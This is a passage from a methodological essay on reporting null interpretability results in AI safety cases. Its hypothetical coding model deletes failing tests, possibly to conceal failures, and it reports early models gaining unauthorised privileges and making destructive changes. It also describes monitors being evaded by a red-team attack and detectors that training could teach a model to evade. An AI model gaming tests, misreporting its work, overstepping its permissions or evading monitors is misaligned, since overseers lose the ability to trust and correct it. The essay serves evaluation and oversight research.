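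The interpretability evidence lacks the kind of detection rates that Anthropic reports in the same document for its automated monitors, which it tested on known bad behaviour. One monitor flagged 93% of the 69 transcripts in which Mythos Preview had completed a hidden side task in a software environment, and about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. If we treat the 1% as false alarms, a transcript without such behaviour is about 14 times as likely to go unflagged as one with it (0.99 / 0.07). The same monitor caught almost nothing when tested against the best attack strategy that a human tester found, so the ratio in that case would be about 1, and the lack of a flag would tell us almost nothing. We can't calculate a ratio for the steering experiment, because Anthropic doesn't report how often it reveals a planted tendency to behave well only in tests.

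In August 2026, Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes the change in its August risk report to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and it names no interpretability result as a reason. The rating was still low three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Any reassurance Anthropic had drawn from examining its models' internals in April was not enough to prevent the increase once the models' behaviour gave cause for concern.

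### Outside reviewers and other developers

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its risk arguments since it first wrote one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models in the summer of 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It showed METR the passages it had removed from the public version, asked whether the removals were appropriate, and edited the report in response to the reviews (Anthropic, 2025). This access matters for inconclusive evidence because a reviewer who sees only the published text cannot tell whether a result was left out because it was sensitive or because it did not help the developer's case.

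For Mythos Preview, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system. Anthropic reports that this uncovered several new weaknesses, none as severe as those it already knew about, and that it has since fixed some of them. The exercise also produced the attack strategy that the monitor almost never caught. An outsider who tries to defeat a tool can reveal a failure that the developer's tests would miss. An equivalent test of an interpretability tool would have outsiders plant and hide tendencies in models, then see whether Anthropic's analysis found them.

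Commentators who read the published documents have mostly accepted the ratings while doubting the method behind them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low, but calls such ratings "a function of vibes" because Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then makes an overall judgement. In the April risk update, Anthropic also combines the interpretability findings with its other evidence by judgement rather than calculation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was moderately reassured by the August report, partly because Anthropic had volunteered alarming information that it could have withheld, but he says this depends on the company not silently omitting the worst of it. That doubt applies especially to interpretability results, because outsiders without access to the model's activations cannot repeat the analysis.

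Google DeepMind used no interpretability evidence in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an omission that its outside reviewers criticised, so overstated findings about the model's internals could not have weakened that case. OpenAI wants Goodfire's analysis mainly for monitoring and debugging training. If Goodfire fails to find the cause of a fault, OpenAI may take longer to fix it, but the failure weakens a claim in a safety case only if OpenAI has cited Goodfire's findings to support that claim.

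## How to write up a result that found no cause

Most readers of a system card or risk report will never have access to the model, so they can judge an unsuccessful search for a cause only by what the evaluators write about it. They may also read about the result in a later document that shortens it, as happened with the steering experiment on Claude Mythos Preview. If evaluators state a result's limits in the same paragraph as the result, later documents are less likely to omit them.

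*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a starting point, although it covers a different kind of evaluation. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and they expect many of the same considerations to apply in other domains. The criteria apply to the reporting, not the experiment, so a weak test can earn full marks if the report makes its weakness clear. A report gets credit only for what is in the document itself, so that readers have all the evidence in one place.

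### What the report should contain

The following list adapts that approach to a search for the cause of a behaviour.

1. The behaviour and its rate. "The model deleted a failing test in 12 of 400 runs" lets a reader work out how uncertain the rate is and how large an experiment would have to be to detect a change in it. The description should not contain a motive. "The model removed obsolete tests" already assumes hypothesis B.

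2. The hypotheses as they stood before the search, with definitions of disputed terms. An explanation that evaluators add after seeing the readings will naturally fit them, so the fit is hardly evidence for it. Definitions matter because they determine which findings count. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. A model that kept deleting tests by mistake and then reported that every test had passed could meet that definition under hypothesis B, but it would "knowingly deceive" its users only under A.

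3. The model version, the layers and tokens, and the data behind each tool. A probe reading describes one place in one network. If evaluators tested an earlier version, McCaslin and colleagues ask for an estimate of how its capabilities differ from those of the released model. Interpretability researchers should also say whether they refitted the tool to the released version, because further training can change what a direction in the activations does.

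4. Every tool and setting that the evaluators tried, including those that showed nothing. Barez and colleagues likewise ask researchers to report failure cases and unexplained behaviours, and not just the favourable metrics. Without the full list, readers cannot tell how much the evaluators' choice of what to report shaped the result.

5. The effort spent, in working hours, computation or tool calls. An afternoon's fruitless search is weaker evidence than a month's. The blue team in AISI's sandbagging game had 160 person-hours for its first phase, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluation methods, so readers have something to compare the figure with.

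6. The controls and their results, such as random steering directions, randomly labelled training data and runs without the behaviour. For probes, Barez and colleagues also want to know whether the finding survives a change of random seed or a different split of the data. A reader needs these results to distinguish a finding about the model from one that almost any network or any direction would have produced.

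7. The measured sensitivity, with the number and kind of planted cases behind it, or a plain statement that nobody measured it. If the report is silent, readers have to guess, and a reader who trusts the developer may guess too high. If a tool did signal something, they need its false-alarm rate as well.

8. What the transcript alone showed, kept apart from what only the tools showed, as the researchers behind CHIVE recommend. The separation is most convincing if someone writes down a reading of the transcript before seeing any tool output, since it is hard to ignore the output afterwards.

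9. The explanations still standing, and whether each would contradict the safety claim. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that people who decide on deployment should record what they do not grasp and whether it matters. A list of surviving explanations gives them the material for such a record.

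10. The result that would have changed the conclusion. If the evaluators cannot name one, their search did not test the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to give such conditions and to say whether they registered them in advance.

The report should also describe any disagreement among the investigators about what the readings meant, which is another of the STREAM criteria. The whole list need not take much space. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. The log of individual readings can go in an appendix, but the sensitivity and the explanations not yet ruled out should appear next to the result, because they determine what it means.

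### Reporting only some of the readings

A probe can read many layers and many tokens, and evaluators seldom know beforehand which will be informative. Suppose they read five layers at four tokens each, which makes 20 readings. Each has a 5% chance of firing when the model is concealing nothing, and the readings are independent. The probability that none of them fires is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the probability that at least one fires by chance is

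1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The evaluators' procedure was to take 20 readings and report any that fired. Each reading has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the whole procedure has a false-alarm rate of 64%. Even if the procedure never missed a case of concealment, a detection would favour concealment by a ratio of only 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6. If the evaluators report only the reading that fired, readers will use the 5% rate with the tool's sensitivity of 0.60, and the detection would seem to favour concealment by a ratio of 12.

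Readings from neighbouring layers tend to agree, so the true chance of at least one false alarm will usually be below 64%. It would be 5% if all 20 readings always agreed. Evaluators can measure it by taking the same 20 readings on runs without concealment and counting how often at least one fires.

A developer writing a safety case has more reason to select null results. Suppose the evaluators apply five independent probes, each with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If the model is concealing its failure, at least one probe will miss it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If the model is concealing nothing, at least one probe will almost certainly not fire. The evaluators can therefore nearly always report that "a concealment probe did not fire", but this report has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of no concealment. The ratio would be 2.4 if they had used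 only that one probe, and about 76 if they had used all five and reported that none fired. Readers therefore can't tell whether the reported null is nearly worthless or part of strong evidence unless they know how many probes the evaluators tried and what the others did.

An evaluator can select a result without being dishonest, by adjusting the layer until the readings make sense and then writing up only the final setting. Deliberate selection also occurs. McCaslin and colleagues note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They also describe a milder problem in AI, where some developers have published results only for models with safeguards already in place.

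One remedy is for the evaluators to write down, before the search, their hypotheses, tools, layers and thresholds, and what they will conclude from each possible outcome. They date the plan and give a copy to someone outside the team. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers that a score below 60%, the level of human novices, will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score will count only as minor evidence that the model has the skill, and will lead to further tests. A low score carries more weight because the test is easier than the real task. Stating this beforehand prevents the developer from reinterpreting a high score later.

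For the coding model, the plan could say that a single detection in the 12 deletion runs will make concealment the leading hypothesis. It could add that the evaluators will describe a null result as evidence against concealment only if the probe's sensitivity on planted cases is at least 0.68, the level that gives a ratio of 3.

The other remedy is a complete log, in which software records every reading with its time, settings and output. Readers can then correct for the number of readings. A standard correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by that number, so if the acceptable rate is 5% and there are 20 readings, each must meet a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. A stricter threshold also makes a null result weaker evidence, so evaluators should state the sensitivity at the threshold they used.

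Researchers can object that exploratory work cannot be fully planned in advance. Nobody could have planned to examine the "test cleanup" feature before finding it, and a plan that forbade unlisted readings would have excluded that finding. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

The objection is sound for the first look at a model, but evaluators should still specify a second one. Once exploration has suggested an explanation, they can fix the feature, the threshold and the prediction, and test them on new runs. This can take many runs if the behaviour is rare. At a rate of 3%, another 12 deletions would take about 400 more. Evaluators could avoid new runs by exploring six of the existing deletions and holding back the other six, but so few runs can rule out very little. A feature that was active in only 80% of deletions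 would still appear in all six held-back runs 26% of the time.

The objection does not apply to the log, because keeping one requires no foresight. If evaluators cannot take a second look, they can label the finding as exploratory and say how many features they examined before picking "test cleanup". Neither remedy stops an evaluator from trying a probe informally and writing the plan afterwards, so both work better if an outsider can inspect the raw records.

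### Choosing the words

Three claims about a null result are easy to confuse. "We found no evidence of concealment" is true even if the search was hopeless or never happened. "We found evidence against concealment" is true only if the result would be less likely if the model were concealing something than if it were not. "Our method could not have detected concealment" also needs evidence, such as the method failing on a positive control.

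To choose between them, evaluators can ask how often their search would have given the same result if the model had been concealing its failure:

| How often the same result would occur under concealment | What the evaluators can write |
|---|---|
| Much less often than without concealment | "We found evidence against concealment", with the sensitivity |
| Somewhat less often | "We found weak evidence against concealment", with the sensitivity |
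| Just as often | "Our method could not have detected concealment" |
| Nobody knows | "We found no evidence of concealment, and we do not know whether our method would have found any" |

The third wording would suit the model Oak in AISI's sandbagging game, where the deception probes failed their positive control. The concealment probe falls between the second and fourth rows. It missed 40% of planted cases, which alone would make the null result weak evidence against concealment. But nobody knows whether it works on cases that arose naturally, so "at most weak evidence" is a fair summary.

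Barez and colleagues list the conclusion that a property is "not encoded" among the inappropriate inferences from low probe accuracy. So even with a good probe, the evaluators could not write that the model has no representation of concealment. They could write only about the 12 runs, the layers they read and the kind of concealment they tested the probe on.

People can understand the same word for probability to mean very different odds. In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had had in mind when they agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. The phrase "fair chance" caused the same kind of misunderstanding before the Bay of Pigs invasion. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* nevertheless accepts "unlikely" as an estimate of the probability of harm, without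 assigning a number to it.

A number beside the word removes most of the ambiguity, but a single number can still mislead. Suppose a probe with an even chance of working on the model finds no evidence of concealment, and the evaluators write that concealment is "unlikely (about 15%)". Readers may credit the search for the low figure, although the evaluators' estimate was already 20% before the search. The evaluators can show how little the search contributed by writing "The search lowered our estimate from 20% to 15%."

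### The same study written up twice

Both of the following accounts describe the invented study of the coding model. The working time and the layer are added details. The first account misleads:

> In testing, the model occasionally removed unit tests that it considered obsolete. To make sure that it was not hiding failures, we examined its internals with three interpretability techniques. A probe for concealment found no evidence that the model was hiding anything. A sparse autoencoder showed that the model was thinking about test cleanup when it deleted the tests, which independently confirms the explanation in its own notes. In a causal test, we suppressed the model's representation of concealment and it still deleted tests, so concealment is unlikely to be the cause. These findings show that the deletions were well-meant tidying and that the model does not knowingly deceive its users.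 Interpretability is a young science and all of its methods have limitations, but the agreement between the three techniques reassures us.

The second gives readers what they need to judge the result:

> The model deleted a failing test in 12 of 400 runs (3%). Before the search, we listed two explanations, that (A) it was knowingly concealing its failure or (B) it took the test for obsolete. One transcript contains the note "removing obsolete test". We spent three days reading layer 20 of the release version, and the appendix logs every reading. A concealment probe fired in none of the 12 runs. It had detected 30 of 50 planted cases, but we do not know whether it detects unplanted ones. An SAE feature labelled "test cleanup" was active, but we have not checked the other 388 runs. The model still deleted the test in 8 of 400 runs when we suppressed a concealment direction, and in 9 when we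 suppressed a random one. These results are at most weak evidence against A. Both explanations remain possible, as do causes we have not thought of. If A is true, the model knowingly deceives users. We would have favoured A if the probe had fired, or if suppressing the concealment direction had reduced deletions clearly more than suppressing random ones.

The two are similar in length, and most of the factual statements in the first are accurate. It misleads through what it leaves out and through wording that assumes the conclusion:

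| First account | Second account | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| "occasionally" | "12 of 400 runs" | Gives a rate that readers can use in their own calculations |
| "tests that it considered obsolete" | "a failing test" | Removes hypothesis B from the description of the behaviour |
| "extensive", "state-of-the-art" | Three days, one layer, a log | Replaces praise with quantities |
| "found no evidence" | No detection in 12 runs, 30 of 50 planted cases caught | Lets readers weigh the null result |
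| "was thinking about test cleanup" | "a feature labelled 'test cleanup'" | Presents the label as a person's or model's hypothesis |
| "independently confirms" | The transcript's note comes first | Shows that the tool repeated something already visible |
| "continued to delete tests" | 8 deletions against 9 | Restores the fall and the random control |
| "all of its methods have limitations" | Unplanted cases and 388 unchecked runs | Names doubts that someone could investigate |

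The sentence about steering is the most deceptive because it is literally true. The model did continue to delete tests, but the sentence would also be true if deletions had fallen from 12 to 1. The first account then presents an experiment too small to support either hypothesis as evidence for B. It ends by calling three weak results an "agreement between three different techniques" and extending a conclusion about 12 deletions to everything the model tells its users.

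### What the EU Code asks for, and what redaction removes

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies to the most capable models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may sign the Code or show by other means that they comply with the law. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later. Signatories must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, before they put a model on the market.

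The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and explain how the developer ran and scored the evaluations and drew out the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random input and output samples from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling protects against hand-picked examples but often misses rare behaviour. Five runs chosen at random from the coding model's 400 would include no deletion about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). The Code partly addresses this by also requiring the report to include any individual run that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

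The Code requires the developer to explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, and to name the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. When the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to leave a safety margin that accounts for the limits of its assessments, such as failure to draw out a model's full abilities or the past accuracy of similar assessments. For the coding model, that margin should reflect the 20 planted cases that the probe missed. The Code also requires scientific rigour, and its glossary lists sufficient sample sizes, statistical power and controls for confounding variables among the ways to show it.

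None of this requires a developer to state a tool's sensitivity. Statistical power comes closest, but it is one example in a long list. The Code also doesn't list interpretability among its examples of evaluation methods, although evaluators are to have access to activations where appropriate. A fruitless search therefore has to appear in the report only if it is "relevant", and the developer is the first to judge that. A null result that the developer cites as reassurance is clearly relevant, and so are the other readings from the same search, because nobody can weigh the cited one without them.

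The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. A signatory has to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs to include only "high-level descriptions" of the results, and the signatory can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A developer could therefore satisfy the Code with a public paragraph much like the first account above, if the AI Office had the details.

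The damage to outside scrutiny depends on what the developer removes. If the report omits the layer and the training texts, a reader cannot judge whether a probe trained on conversations is likely to work on code. Nobody else can establish what a careful reader would have noticed unaided unless the transcripts are included. Removing the sensitivity or the number of readings does the most harm, because readers then cannot tell how much weight to give a null result.

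Evaluators can usually publish every number in the checklist, even if they keep the detector's design private. They may have good reasons to withhold the design, since someone who knew the detector's layer, threshold and training data could train a model to evade it. But an attacker would gain little from knowing that a probe caught 30 of 50 planted cases, or that 19 other readings showed nothing.

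They should also mark each removal, because readers cannot tell an unmarked cut from work that nobody did. In a sample answer, McCaslin and colleagues label the redactions with what is missing and roughly how long it was, for example four protocol steps of about 600 words. When details have to stay private, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. METR had a similar role for Anthropic's pilot sabotage report.

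An outside reviewer's statement is only as reliable as the material the reviewer received. A reviewer who sees one probe result can confirm that the developer described it correctly, but not that it was the only one. For a search that found no cause, the reviewer needs the complete log and should state how many readings the log contains, how many of them fired, and whether the withheld details change what the result means.

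## When to leave the result out of the safety argument

The coding model's developer can count a finding from the unsuccessful search as support for the claim that the model does not knowingly deceive its users. It can instead record the finding and give it no weight, or enter it as a defeater, a doubt that the argument has to answer before anyone relies on the claim.

One search can produce findings for more than one of these uses. The probe's null result could support the claim. The 12 deletions are a defeater because the claim is false if hypothesis A (the model knowingly conceals its failure) is true. The 20 planted cases that the probe missed are also a defeater, but they count against the null result rather than the claim, so they matter only if the developer relies on the null result.

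### Out of the argument, but still in the record

A safety argument needs to include only the evidence its claims rest on, but the record should include everything the evaluators tried, partly because the weight of a result can change later. Suppose a year from now somebody confirms that another coding model was hiding its failures, and the concealment probe fires in 18 of 20 of that model's runs. The old null result would then deserve more weight than it had at the time, but nobody could reassess it if the developer had deleted it.

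A complete record also makes it harder for a developer to exclude only the unfavorable results. If the probe had fired in three of the 12 runs, the developer could have dropped the finding by objecting that nobody knew how the probe behaved on unplanted cases. The same objection applies to a null result, but the developer has less reason to raise it. The tests below therefore apply only to evidence offered as support. A finding that counts against the claim stays in the case as an open doubt until somebody explains it, even if the tool that produced it is poor.

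The deletions stay in the case for the same reason. Failing to find their cause does not make them less frequent or less worrying. If the developer leaves out all the interpretability results, it still has a deletion rate of 3% and hypothesis A unresolved, as it did before the search. It can keep looking for the cause or argue for a different claim, such as "No change that deletes a test reaches users without a person's approval." This claim is about the process around the model, so it can hold whether the model was hiding a failure or tidying up, and evaluators can test it without knowing the motive. The claim about knowing deception would still be open, and the developer would have to say so or withdraw it.

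The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows what can happen when people preparing a safety case do not take open doubts seriously. On 2 September 2006 the reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, severely criticised the aircraft's safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his finding of a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

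Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one, but the manufacturers handed it over as complete. He describes such cases as self-fulfilling, because the people writing them argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining how it might be unsafe. He recommended calling them "risk cases". He also endorses advice from the safety engineers John McDermid and Tim Kelly to argue that the risks are controlled and to show where more work is needed.

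Kelly also described the "apologetic safety case", in which the author admits that something does not work as intended and explains why this is acceptable. "The model deletes failing tests, but a concealment probe did not fire" would be an example. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when engineers use them properly. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the common objections to safety cases but agree that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

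An engineer could have found the Nimrod's hazard by looking at where the fuel and the hot pipe were. Evaluators have no comparable way to inspect a language model's motives, so doubts about those motives can remain unresolved for a long time. This makes it more tempting to settle them with weak evidence.

### Tests for counting a result as support

A result should count as support only if it passes all of the following tests. A result that fails any of them should still be recorded, but failing a test does not make it evidence against the claim.

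A result with a likelihood ratio close to 1 cannot support anything. The steering experiment is an example. Suppose that under hypothesis A, suppressing the concealment direction would cut the deletion rate by one percentage point more than suppressing a random direction. Under hypothesis B (the model takes the test for obsolete), the two would have the same effect. The observed difference was 0.25 points, with a standard error of 1.02. It was therefore 0.25 points from B's prediction and 0.75 from A's, and the likelihood ratio in favour of B is

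exp[(0.75² − 0.25²) / (2 × 1.02²)] ≈ 1.3.

This would lower the probability of concealment from 0.20 to 0.16, and any doubt about whether the steering direction works on code would make the change smaller. No single cut-off suits every claim, so the developer should work out in advance how large a change in probability would affect its decision, and use that as the cut-off.

The evaluators also need to have measured how often each method detects the kind of cause they want to rule out. Nobody knows how often the SAE would show a concealment feature in a run where the model was concealing something. The probe caught 30 of 50 planted cases, but the developer has to give a reason to think that concealment that arose in ordinary training would look similar. Without such a reason, a report can fairly call the null result "at most weak evidence", but a safety argument should give it no weight,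 because there the developer has the burden of proof.

Another test is whether an intervention supports any causal claim. The "test cleanup" feature fails this test if the developer cites it as the reason for the deletions, because nobody has suppressed the feature and counted deletions again. CHIVE would call such a reading "suggestive evidence" at most. The same reading could support a claim about what the model represented if evaluators had validated the label.

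A safety argument should not count the same evidence twice. If the developer has already cited the note "removing obsolete test" from one transcript, the "test cleanup" feature adds nothing to it. The other 11 transcripts may have no such note, but they show the model deleting a test, so anyone would expect to see a feature for cleaning up tests there. Another reason to keep the feature in the record is that it would become more useful if the developer had to withdraw the note, for instance because the model's written explanations turned out to be unreliable.

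A reviewer must also be able to check the result. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the claim. A fragile claim may be true, but people tend to treat it as better supported than it is. To check the probe's null result, a reviewer would need the activations from the 12 runs, the probe and its threshold, and the 50 planted cases. These do not all need to be public if a competent outsider has them.

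Seth and Sankarapu propose that an outside verifier rerun the developer's analysis inside secure hardware, with the model's weights sealed, and publish the outcome whether or not the result reproduces. They think this is feasible now for probes and smaller interventions on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They do not think current secure hardware can handle full interventions on models with 405 billion parameters or more without prohibitive cost. A developer may therefore have a sound result about one of the largest models that no outsider can reproduce this way. That result should stay in the record, marked as unchecked.

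| Finding from the coding model | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12 deletions in 400 runs | Defeater of the safety claim | Nobody has established the cause |
| The probe did not fire | Record without weight | Nobody has shown that it detects unplanted concealment |
| The probe missed 20 of 50 planted cases | Defeater of the null result | It could have missed the same thing here |
| The "test cleanup" feature was active | Record without weight | No intervention, and mostly visible in the transcript |
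| 8 deletions with the concealment direction suppressed, 9 with a random one | Record without weight | Likelihood ratio of about 1.3 at best |

### Tools that have shaped the model

To decide whether to leave a result out, the developer also needs to know the model's history, because a tool's readings lose value as evidence if the developer used them to train the model or to choose which version to release.

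In a footnote to his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that researchers hold back from training to check what a model has really learned. He argues that training directly on interpretability readings would destroy their independence. Using them repeatedly within one production run to decide how to change the training would leak the same information, but much more slowly. The mechanism is easy to follow, but the argument does not rest on measurements.

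Suppose a developer penalises the coding model during training whenever the concealment probe fires. The model can avoid the penalty by concealing less or by representing concealment in a way that the probe does not detect, and either change produces a null result. If training had the second effect and cut the probe's sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.10, the likelihood ratio of a null result would fall from 2.4 to 1.06. The earlier detection rate of 30 out of 50 planted cases would no longer apply, because the evaluators measured it before training changed the representations. Repeating the measurement on new planted cases might not help much, since training would have favoured the forms of concealment that the probe misses.

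Choosing between versions can have a similar effect even if nobody trains on the probe. Suppose the developer trains five versions of a model and releases the first on which the probe does not fire. If all five conceal their failures, and the probe's misses are independent, at least one will probably pass. The null result on the released version then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, the same as a null result picked from five probes. The result is this weak because the versions share the fault. If each version had an independent 20% chance of concealing failures, testing would filter out some of the bad ones, and the version that passed would have a probability of about 0.10 of concealing failures, the same as after a single test. But versions trained on similar data with similar methods are likely to share many of their faults.

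Anthropic discusses this problem in the risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, under the name "Goodharting". It reports that it does not train against any monitoring of the model's written reasoning or activations, with two exceptions. First, it filtered some training data based on transcripts from earlier models, using filters that had access to those models' reasoning. Second, a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, mainly in computer use and office tasks. Both exceptions involve written reasoning, so they weaken evidence from what the model writes more directly than evidence from its activations.

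Anthropic acts on the results of its audits and monitoring, so these influence training indirectly. To limit this influence, it keeps three sets of data separate. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a simple evaluation that recreates it, then uses that evaluation to develop a fix. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the audit or monitoring data nor the evaluation. For example, staff saw early versions of Mythos Preview gain privileges they should not have had and make destructive changes, so Anthropic added training environments that penalise such behaviour. It says it built these without repeatedly checking them against any evaluation.

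These precautions are sensible, and Anthropic's statement is unusually specific. But Anthropic bases its conclusion that the risk of overfitting is low on its procedures, and doesn't report a measurement of how much information leaked. A developer that wants to use an interpretability result to support a safety argument should say whether anyone used the tool's readings to train the model, filter data or choose a version, and how often the readings led to a change in training. If the coding model's developer had filtered its training data with the concealment probe, it should leave the null result out and use a substantially different probe that it had held back.

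### The removal test

In the removal test, an assessor deletes an item from the argument, along with any inference that depends on it, and checks whether the conclusion still holds. The argument does not need the item if the conclusion holds with the same confidence. If the conclusion fails, the argument depends on the item, which should then be examined more closely than anything else in the argument.

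Suppose the coding model's developer will claim that the model does not knowingly deceive its users only if the probability of concealment is below 0.10. Taken at face value, the probe's null result has a ratio of 2.4 and lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.095, just under the limit. Without the null result, the probability stays at 0.20, which is too high. The claim therefore depends on a probe that nobody has validated on unplanted cases. If the probe had only an even chance of working on this model, the probability would be 0.15, and the developer could not make the claim even with the null result.

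Removing items one at a time can miss such dependence. Suppose a second concealment probe also gives a null result, and the two overlap so much that their combined ratio is only 3.2. Together they lower the probability of concealment to 0.07. Removing either one raises it only to 0.095, so each seems unnecessary, but removing both brings it back to 0.20. An assessor should also remove, as a group, all items that could fail for the same reason, such as all the probes trained on similar texts or all the interpretability evidence.

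For example, Anthropic's argument did not need the white-box work that "further reassured" the company about its earlier models. Anthropic had already judged hidden goals in those models very unlikely on other grounds, so it could have put the work in the record and left the sentence about it out of the argument. A developer with no other answer to the possibility of hidden goals could not do the same.

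An item can be worth keeping even if the safety argument passes the removal test without it, because a second, independent line of evidence protects the conclusion if the first turns out to be wrong. But the backup has to be strong enough to support the conclusion without the main evidence, and an item with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 is too weak to do that.

### Whether weak evidence does any harm

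There are good reasons to include weak results. Any result with a likelihood ratio above 1 provides some support, so leaving it out discards information. Five independent results with a ratio of 1.5 combine to 7.6, more than most single probes can provide. A strict cut-off can also include one result and exclude another that is nearly identical. Readers can discount a result they find unconvincing.

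That case assumes that the results are independent, that nobody selected them and that readers give them the right weight. Selection alone can create apparent support where there is none. Suppose evaluators run ten experiments, of which five favour the safety claim by a ratio of 1.3 and five count against it by the same ratio, so that together they cancel out. If the developer includes only the five favourable ones, they appear to support the claim by a ratio of 3.7, even if each is reported accurately.

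Weak items also take up reviewers' attention. If a reviewer spends a week on the labels of SAE features, that leaves less time to examine the deletions. One of Haddon-Cave's complaints about military safety cases was that they gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones.

Experiments on explanations give reason to doubt that readers discount weak evidence properly. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation, and asked how satisfying the explanation was. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only restated it. Half of the explanations also contained irrelevant neuroscience, such as "Brain scans indicate that this 'curse' happens because of the frontal lobe brain circuitry". *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff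 and colleagues, 2024) reports that the added neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a neuroscience class. It did not have that effect on 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* explains that the jargon was irrelevant mainly because it translated information already in the description into neuroscientific terms. Similarly, when a transcript shows the model deleting a test, citing the "test cleanup" feature mostly restates in interpretability terms what the transcript already shows.

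The later evidence is mixed but on the whole supports a small effect. Väth and colleagues report that a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople. Other studies had ruled out the extra length of the explanations as the cause. In Väth and colleagues' own preregistered experiment, 430 people of varying expertise rated explanations of 18 findings. Adding neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, and its effect did not differ significantly between good and bad explanations.

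Their classroom data, from 887 biology and biochemistry students over 15 years, suggest the opposite. On a scale from −2 to 2, irrelevant neuroscience lowered the average rating of a good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the rating of a bad one. The students rated explanations of only one finding, and the results varied a lot from year to year. A separate claim, that pictures of brains make an article more convincing, has weaker support. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* reports several failed attempts to replicate it.

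Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, found that people judged a neuroscience study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed and judged the same study poor when it did not.

These experiments used neuroscience and mostly lay readers, so they are only an analogy for how a reviewer would react to a probe or a feature label. Researchers could test this directly by giving reviewers two versions of a safety argument, identical except that one includes an uninformative interpretability result, and comparing how confident they become. Until somebody does, the analogy supports the modest precaution of putting a weak result in the record, with its likelihood ratio, and leaving it out of the argument. Specialists may discount a weak result correctly, but the executives and officials who read a safety case often are not specialists,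 and they lose little if the result is only in the record.

Leaving weak results out of the argument is a sensible default. A developer can reasonably include them if it includes every result of the same kind, favourable or not, and shows how much the results overlap. It could then justify a higher combined likelihood ratio than any single result would support.

### What interpretability can be expected to contribute

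People who agree about a probe can still disagree about whether safety cases need interpretability at all. Seth and Sankarapu argue that they do, at least for claims that a model has no dangerous hidden property, because a model that suppresses a hidden objective during testing can produce the same results as a model without one. They accept that behavioural tests are adequate for many other claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability. Amodei similarly compares behavioural tests for deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer has some use but nobody should depend on it. He hopes for something like a brain scan that finds most of a model's problems, and in 2025 he expected interpretability to make this possible within five to ten years.

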